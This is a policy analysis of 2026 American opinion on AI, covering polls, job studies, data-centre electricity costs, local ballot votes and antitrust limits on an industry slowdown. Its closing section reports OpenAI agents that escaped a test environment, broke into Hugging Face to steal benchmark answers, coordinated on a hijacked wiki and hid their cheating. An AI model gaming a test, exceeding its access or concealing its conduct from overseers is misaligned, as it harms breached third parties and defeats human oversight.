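Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity's survival. This is often taken to mean that most Americans expect it to, but a person can be concerned about something unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by The Argument, an online magazine, which asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June how likely human extinction from AI was. In that poll, 27% called it likely, which is still a large share but well below 73%.

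Mentioning cost can change opinion even more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported building a data centre in their area. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it added $50. Support for regulation could fall in the same way if voters came to believe that safety rules would cost them money.

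The administration warns that the US could lose to China if regulation slows AI development. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards mentioned slower development but not China, so some of the 86% might change their minds if they thought China would take the lead. Most probably wouldn't, since far more people in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority to keeping AI under human control than to competing with China.

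### Why a large majority may not move policy

AI is a low-salience issue, meaning that people have opinions about it but give it little weight when they vote. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but still left it out of their top two. Fewer than one in ten of those who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue.

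People have to pay for rent and groceries this month, while an AI disaster may never happen, and most people see no way to prevent one. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving lorries will take his job, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

Politicians risk less by going against public opinion on AI because few voters treat it as a priority. A Republican senator who votes against AI safety rules may disappoint most Republicans in the state, but will lose only those who care more about AI than about immigration or prices and are willing to stay home or vote for a Democrat because of it. AI companies, however, notice every vote on the subject.

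The groups that spend money on AI policy seem to understand this. Two competing groups spent more than $50 million on nearly 50 races in the 2026 midterms through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. Yet their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, Curi (2026) reported on election day in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. The opponents of regulation may also have avoided the subject because they knew their position was unpopular.

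AI may matter more to voters now than it did in The Argument's poll, which came before the AI break-ins of the summer and the public warnings of September. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of registered voters in late September preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But respondents were judging candidates on AI alone, which people don't do when they vote. So although the result is good evidence of what voters would like, it is weak evidence of what would change their vote.

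Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. In the Quinnipiac poll, 42% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% chose Republicans. AP-NORC polled adults at about the same time and let them answer that they trusted neither party. 39% chose neither, 23% the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The Democratic lead was 2 points in that poll, compared with 13 in Quinnipiac's, so much of the larger lead probably came from people who trust neither party but weakly prefer the Democrats.

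Many of the people who want rules also doubt that Washington can write good ones. Fox News found early in 2026 that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. Opponents of a bill can win over these voters by persuading them that it would not work, even if the voters still think AI is unsafe.

### The fear of losing jobs

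Americans are more pessimistic about the country's jobs than about their own. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States within 20 years, and 5% expected more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% worried that AI could put them or a family member out of work (Konduparty, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried about losing their jobs or having their hours cut because of AI.

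Part of the difference arises because Pew asked people to look 20 years ahead and the other pollsters did not. But the difference also helps explain why AI is a low priority for voters. A person who expects other people to lose their jobs eventually has less reason to vote on the issue than someone who expects to be laid off next year.

### What the employment studies found

The best-known evidence that AI has already led to job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They sorted occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, then compared workers of different ages.

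Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI spread. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs, and so had young workers in jobs that AI can't easily do, such as nursing aide. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task in place of a worker rather than to help a worker do it. Wages had barely changed, so employers seemed to be hiring fewer beginners instead of paying them less.

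A team from Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reached a more reassuring conclusion in October 2025. They used the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly Americans were moving between occupations, since great disruption from AI should make the mix of jobs change unusually fast. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the mix changed only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet, and the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT. The share of people working in occupations highly exposed to AI stayed about the same.

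These findings are compatible, because a serious problem for one small group can barely affect national figures. Suppose that one worker in twelve is aged 22 to 25, and that a fifth of workers that age are in the most exposed occupations. If employment in this exposed group falls by 13%, the country loses about 0.2% of its jobs. The Yale researchers' measure could easily miss a loss of that size, even though a graduate who can't find a first programming job would notice it.

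Economists mainly disagree about what caused the fall. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring, which usually hurts beginners first. The Stanford economists tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same company, and they found a similar pattern when they left out technology companies. This weakens the objection, but a company short of money might still cut junior programmers before anyone else. The timing also fits their explanation poorly, because employment among young programmers began to fall when AI could do much less of their work than it can now.

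More recent evidence is similarly mixed. Economists at Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not clearly risen among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 for those jobs. The wider job market makes the cause harder to isolate. Employment had shrunk in five of the nine months before early March, according to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, and a record 25% of unemployed workers had four-year degrees the previous November. But American employers added 172,000 jobs in May, and unemployment held steady. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argued around then that AI was creating jobs and that there was no evidence of it destroying them.

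The public therefore fears much more damage to jobs than studies have measured so far. That does not make the fear unreasonable, because Pew asked about the next 20 years, while the Stanford and Yale studies used data from 2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The studies give good reason to worry about people starting their careers, but they do not yet show widespread unemployment caused by AI.

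### What politicians have proposed for workers

The administration has mostly offered research and training. The 2025 AI Action Plan asked federal statistical agencies to study AI's effect on employment, proposed a research hub at the Labor Department, and suggested using existing funds to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. None of this limits how companies use AI, so it fits within the light-touch policy.

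Hawley and Warner's bill on AI layoffs would also require large employers to report jobs they left unfilled because of AI. Those jobs matter at least as much as layoffs if AI mainly reduces hiring. Companies might not know or admit why they cut a job, but their reports would still give researchers data they badly need.

Politicians on the left want to redistribute some of the gains from AI. In September 2025, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for training and for workers who lose their jobs. The next month, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called for a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. He warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. That figure is much weaker evidence than the payroll records because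 his staff used ChatGPT to estimate which jobs machines could take over.

### Republican voters and Republican leaders

Republicans and Democrats are closest on what they want from AI policy, and further apart on how urgent the problem is and whether the government has done enough. The YouGov poll and *Trump and AI* in the table below used online panels, so their results warrant more caution than those from random samples. The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, which may have influenced how it worded its questions.

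| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Poll, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more robust AI rules | 82% | 77% | 5 | AI Policy Institute |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 | Pew |
| Worry about AI job losses in their household | 61% | 47% | 14 | Reuters/Ipsos |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC |
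| Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |

The AI Policy Institute's figures come from *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026), and the last row comes from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026).

The parties may have moved apart during 2026. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September. The two pollsters use different methods, so some of the change may not be real. In a survey about company reputations that The Washington Times (2026) described in May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. If AI becomes a partisan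 issue, Republicans in Congress will find it easier to vote against regulation.

For now, Republican voters differ most from their national leaders on whether safety should come before speed. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety first and 18% put innovation first. Asked which Trump put first, 42% of Republicans said innovation and 28% said safety. Trump has argued that slowing AI down might give China an advantage, but 54% of Republican voters think it is developing too fast. Nearly every House Republican voted for the budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws, yet about half of Republican voters say the government has done too little on AI. Republican governors who defended their states' AI laws were closer to the party's voters than its leaders in Washington were.

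Republican voters and leaders agree more about China and economic growth. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries such as China and growing the economy highly important, which may be why Trump so often defends his AI policy in those terms.

Most Republicans either want something different from what they think Trump wants on AI safety or have no firm view of his policy, but few disapprove of how he has handled it. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure.

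## Data centres, electricity bills and local votes

Few Americans base their vote on AI, but many have strong views about a data centre planned near their homes. A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest ones built for AI use as much electricity as a city. One gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of continuous power would supply roughly 800,000 American homes. Neighbours complain about noise, water use and pollution from gas generators, while people who live far from any data centre worry about their electricity bills.

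That worry is well founded in some parts of the country and mostly mistaken in others. It helped produce one of the clearest results of the November 2026 elections, when voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those measures govern what companies may build and where, but none of them regulates AI models.

### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

A monopoly utility owns the wires that serve a home, and a state commission decides how much money the utility may collect. The commission then divides that sum among classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories. It usually considers each class's electricity use, demand at the busiest hours and number of customers.

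A new data centre adds to the utility's costs, but it also helps pay the existing ones. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, all at the same rate. A new data centre would need another 2 million megawatt-hours a year. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are realistic.

| What happens | Fixed costs per year | Share paid by a household using 10 megawatt-hours |
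|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $500 million | $500 |
| The utility has spare plants and lines | $520 million | $433 |
| The utility must build new plants and lines | $640 million | $533 |
| It builds them, but the data centre never opens | $640 million | $640 |

A commission can protect households in the third case by charging the data centre for everything built to serve it. This is difficult because a new high-voltage line usually serves other customers too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated that in 2024 utilities in seven states passed on $4.3 billion of data-centre connection costs to their customers generally.

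Regulators have also begun to deal with the fourth case. In July 2025, Ohio's commission ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, so many of the original requests were probably speculative. Virginia's regulators created a separate class for Dominion Energy's largest customers, with minimum payments for 14 years, starting in 2027.

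### Capacity prices in the mid-Atlantic

These rules don't help with scarcity, which raises the price of electricity for everyone in a region. The best example is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in Washington, DC, and all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and sets the price of this capacity by auction. Most plants receive the same price, set by the most expensive offer PJM has to accept. A data centre that pushes this price up therefore makes capacity more expensive for everyone, not just itself.

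The table shows what the main auction price would cost a household that needs 2 kilowatts of capacity. Each year starts in June.

| Year | Price per megawatt per day | Household's cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $1.76 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $16.42 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $20.02 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $20.28 |

The last two prices would have been higher without a cap, which PJM agreed to after Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint.

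Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, calculated that the 2025–26 auction would have cost $9.3 billion less without existing and forecast demand from data centres, or 63% of the $14.7 billion total. If that share applied evenly, about $10 of the household's $16.42 would be due to data centres. Actual bills vary because utilities buy power in different ways. New Jersey's regulators announced that typical household bills would rise by 17% to 20% in June 2025, mainly because of the auction.

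The 63% figure reflects tight supply as well as demand from data centres. Old plants had closed, and PJM had lowered its estimate of how much it could rely on gas plants in winter. With more spare plants, the same data centres would have raised the price far less. Some of the forecast demand may also never appear, but customers still pay for it once it has raised the auction price.

### Why studies disagree

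Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025). They compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that faster growth in demand tended to go with lower average prices, as in the second row of the invented example. They attributed sharp price rises mostly to other causes, including wildfires in California, the replacement of old poles and wires, and the price of gas. Nationally, electricity prices rose about as fast as inflation over those years.

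Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found in December 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs at the time. But they expected the growth in demand to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the cost of generating power by 8% nationally by 2030, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia.

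These studies disagree mostly because they cover different periods. Wiser and colleagues studied years when many utilities had power to spare, and their data ended before PJM's higher capacity prices reached customers in June 2025. The forecasts cover years in which utilities will have to build more capacity. The results also depend on which price is measured. Bloomberg News reported in 2025 that wholesale electricity in some places near data centres cost 267% more than it had five years earlier. But wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, and prices in 2020 were unusually low because of the pandemic.

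Data centres have therefore raised bills substantially in PJM's region, but there is little evidence that they had done so nationwide by 2024. Similar increases are likely in more regions as spare capacity runs out.

### The votes of 3 November

Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states in its final tally (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven.

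| Measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | |
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban, such as on large data centres only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month data centre moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
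| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Illinois |
| **Rejected** | | |
| Advisory vote in favour of data centres | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning of land for data centres | 4 | Ohio |
| Permission to build on a particular site | 1 | Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of certain developments, including data centres.

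Early reports gave different totals, partly because they counted different things. Only 27 measures passed, so any report that more than 30 had passed must have included some that voters rejected. A count of 38 jurisdictions probably includes Wilmington, Ohio, only once, although it voted on four rezoning measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) refers to thirteen states, which may include places that voted on other dates.

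Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centre development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). An organiser in Ohio told Ruddock that several bans there had passed with more than 70% of the vote. The six local votes held earlier in the year also went against data centres. Monterey Park, California, banned them in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

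More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so the votes overrepresent towns where opponents had already organised. But people elsewhere feel much the same. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 76% said they would oppose a new data centre where they live.

Some of the votes affect very large projects. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. They also approved a ban, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves the final say over a site where, according to Ballotpedia News, a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus.

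Most local bans have had much less effect. By October, more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Many towns pass bans before anyone has proposed a data centre there, and a developer can often choose another town. Nine of the 40 votes against data centres in November were only advisory.

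### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

A state government can do much more than a town. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on data centres until the legislature passed new protections. She wants developers to use licensed union labour, stop using non-disclosure agreements and show that households won't pay more for power or water. She also wants to end their tax breaks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review that she supported them in 2023.

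Abbott had changed his mind too. He signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centres in 2015 and was still calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025. In June 2026, after protests in rural areas, he said he wanted to end the exemption. His opponent promised a pause, and Abbott ordered one on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres while other agencies studied their effects.

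Abbott's pause did not work well. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that advocacy groups had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. Some applications had gone through an automated filing system, and the regulator then suspended 17 approvals. By 16 November, less than two weeks after Abbott lost, the regulator was issuing permits again (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). One of the first went to a gas plant of about 750 megawatts for SpaceX's proposed data centre in South Texas. The pause was supposed to last until the grid operator published its findings, which it had not yet done.

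Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. From that day, according to Mesa, she can replace Abbott's directives with her own, choose who chairs the utility commission and the environmental regulator, and nominate new commissioners when seats become vacant, subject to state Senate approval. But no single state office decides whether a Texas project goes ahead, and she has said her moratorium would cover new permits, so companies could probably finish much of what they have started. New laws would generally not take effect until 1 September.

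Repealing the tax exemption may be the easiest of her promises to keep. Of the 31 state senators, 23 support a bill to do so, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the finance committee. The research group Good Jobs First puts the cost of the exemption at close to $3.3 billion, Ruddock reports. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, at least 25 other states considered bills in 2026 to restrict or end such subsidies and eight passed one, but only Maine repealed its subsidies completely.

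In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat from the Republican Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Opposition to data centres was already widespread in the state, which had 125 local moratoria on election day, according to Rogelberg's *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (2026). An October poll found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban. Brown has less direct power over data centres than Hinojosa, since a senator can't refuse a building permit or set an electricity rate. He can propose federal laws, question executives at hearings, and vote on nominees to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale markets such as PJM's. Ohio's new governor, a Democrat who also campaigned against the build-out, will have more say over data centres in the state.

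The election that could affect bills most directly was in Georgia. Democrats won a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission, which sets the rates of the state's main utility, Georgia Power, and will control it for the first time since 1996. The commission had already approved about 10 gigawatts of new power supply in December 2025, mostly for data centres, but the new majority can still influence how much of the cost households pay. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have each called for a statewide pause on data-centre construction. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new very large data centres.

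It is hard to know how many votes the issue changed. Ruddock points out that one issue rarely decides elections for high office, and that voters were also angry about prices and corruption. In Texas, Ellis County receives more requests for data centre permits than any other county, yet it voted for Abbott. The campaigns do show that candidates saw little risk in attacking data centres. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

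### What Washington has offered

The administration has tried to speed up the building of data centres while persuading companies to pay for the power. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them. The order helps most on federal land or where a project needs a federal environmental review. It does little for a developer held up by a town's zoning law, and Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws largely preserved local control over data centres.

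In January 2026, the White House and governors from PJM's region urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would sign 15-year contracts to pay for new power plants. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy enough new generation for their data centres, and to pay for the grid upgrades they need even if they use less power than planned.

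If the companies kept these promises, they would protect households from the third and fourth cases in the invented example. But the pledge has no penalty for breaking it, so customers depend on state regulators to turn it into binding contracts. The pledge would also do little about scarcity in PJM unless the new plants opened as early as the data centres, which is difficult because gas turbine manufacturers have waiting lists of several years. Companies can instead generate power on site, as SpaceX plans to do in Texas, but that may increase air pollution for the neighbours.

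The pledge was still voluntary a month after the November vote. The new Democratic majorities in Congress can investigate data centres, but Trump can veto any bill they pass, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

### What a slowdown could cost

Opponents of moratoria can point to AI investment's contribution to economic growth, though estimates of it vary widely. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Barack Obama, calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4% of the economy. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the first nine months of that year to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution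 of AI investment to growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

Imports explain most of the disagreement. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $70 million of that goes to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, American output rises by only $30 million. Furman counted the whole $100 million, while Hatzius subtracted the imports. Hatzius's method is a better guide to what the economy would lose if construction slowed, because much of the lost spending would have gone abroad. But it leaves out the effect on share prices, and a sudden stop would hurt builders, electricians and lenders. The sums have also grown. In early 2026, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, roughly 2% of the American economy, though they would spend some of it abroad.

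Stanciuc reports that Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Restrictions would stop much less than that, because some states may only impose conditions, and developers can finish existing projects or move new ones. Texas matters most because it has a quarter of the country's planned AI build-out, according to a CNN figure cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). If the two figures are comparable, Texas accounts for more than half of the capacity that restrictions could affect.

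So far, a lack of power and other constraints have delayed more data centre projects than moratoria have, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Analysts quoted by Revell expected spending on AI to stay strong in 2027 despite the election. A statewide moratorium in Texas lasting until September could change this, especially if other large states copied it.

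### Whether opponents of data centres want rules for AI models

Some politicians think the two causes are merging. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centres an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, campaigned on both. In the NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice between candidates for Congress. This can be reconciled with the poll in which only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A voter can have many "major" factors, and NBC asked about AI and data centres together, so someone worried only about an electricity bill could have said yes.

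If the 76% who would oppose a local data centre and the 86% who told Quinnipiac that they wanted independent safety standards came from the same population, at least 62% of that population would hold both views. That overlap would exist even if the two opinions were unrelated. A poll showing that opponents of data centres support AI safety rules more strongly than their neighbours do would be better evidence of a connection.

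People's comments and votes suggest a weaker connection. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. The ballot measures deal with land, megawatts and tax breaks, so they would usually apply equally to a data centre that streams films and one that trains a frontier model. A company that can't build in Piqua can train the same model in another state, with no change in safeguards.

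Hinojosa's plans are similar. Her proposed laws cover labour, secrecy, subsidies and household bills, but not what AI systems do. Since winning, she has told CNN that she doesn't hate data centres, and told Fox News that she looks forward to working with Elon Musk if it benefits Texans. A politician could give these voters most of what they ask for by making companies pay for their own power, without regulating the models.

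## The Hugging Face breach and the calls to slow down

The AI incident that most alarmed politicians in 2026 began with OpenAI testing models on its own systems, so a ban on data centres would not have prevented it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. By mid-September, the heads of the leading AI companies wanted to slow down together, and Trump had told them that the country needed no new rules.

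### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The experts who built it suspected that some of the problems were impossible. The models reached the same conclusion, which appears to have led them to cheat, Fortune (2026) reported. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and took them from its database. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and a stronger prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The company had left some safeguards off to see the models' full abilities.

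Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the breach. According to Liu, Painter said the agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, and that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

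People drew very different conclusions from the breach. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax". There is no public evidence that the agents were pursuing anything beyond good test results, so Cotra's estimate is hard to support with a number. But the hoax theory is wrong, since Hugging Face itself detected the attack before it knew who was responsible. The concealment is the most worrying part, because a company has to see this behaviour in order to correct it.

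### What OpenAI knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents start using a German website as a message board |
| 4 July | OpenAI has an internal security incident and tries to stop its agents messaging each other |
| 9 July | The agents begin to break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
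| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| 4 September | Reuters reveals the German incident |
| 5–6 September | OpenAI acknowledges it |

OpenAI therefore knew that something was wrong five days before the breach began. It did not mention the 4 July incident in its first statement, and its executives described it only in August, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent", according to The Record in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

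The German incident did more damage to OpenAI's credibility. *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026) reported that agents had taken over a programming wiki and used it for two months to coordinate without human supervision. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter), the Reuters article that broke the story, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. If so, they probably knew about the incident when they published the August report, nine days before the Reuters article appeared.

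OpenAI had said publicly on 28 July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. That may well have been true, because posting messages on a wiki is less serious than breaking into a company's database. But outsiders could not check the claim while OpenAI alone decided which incidents to disclose.

### From a resignation to a call for slower progress

On 3 September, the day before the Reuters story, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It was more capable than its predecessors but harder to monitor, and Irwin reports that some of the company's employees were "deeply concerned". On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had since found several more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

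On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. That week, three Anthropic researchers publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

The same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and for permission under antitrust law for rivals to coordinate the slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported a slowdown. By Monday 14 September, the leaders of most major AI companies had called for one, according to Chitwood (2026) in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*. OpenAI had also begun asking members of Congress whether companies could legally agree to slow down, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI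 Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*.

OpenAI's agents escaped from another secure test environment on the weekend of 19 September, and the company paused training for a second time, according to a Fortune headline a week later.

### Why an agreed slowdown might be illegal

Any company can slow down by itself, but it may lose customers to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted them all to slow down together. But the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that none of them would release a better model before June, their customers would lose any improvements that competition would have produced in the meantime.

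Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever the excuse. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety does not fit easily into that test. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the justices answered that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

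The Justice Department has also sued companies for agreeing to slow down a technology. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies could argue that delaying a dangerous technology is different from delaying pollution controls. A judge might accept that distinction, but executives would probably not want to rely on it, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

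The risk depends on what the companies actually agree to do:

| Action | Likely position under antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Legal, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals warn each other about security flaws | Usually legal |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress to require delays | Legal, as a form of petitioning the government |
| Rivals use the same safety test, and each decides when to release | Probably legal, depending on the details |
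| Rivals agree not to release better models before a certain date | Probably illegal without an exemption |
| Congress makes every developer wait | Legal |

White House encouragement alone would not make an agreement legal. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to sue them, but private plaintiffs could still do so.

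By 19 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI faced a lawsuit alleging that they had already agreed to slow down and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for rules, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Proving an agreement will be their hardest task, because executives can publicly favour a slowdown without promising each other anything. Anthropic and OpenAI also released stronger models in the following months, which makes it harder to show that the companies slowed down.

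The administration was unsympathetic to the request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for regulation, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving his personal view, but the administration later called the request "moat-digging" (creating barriers to competitors), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

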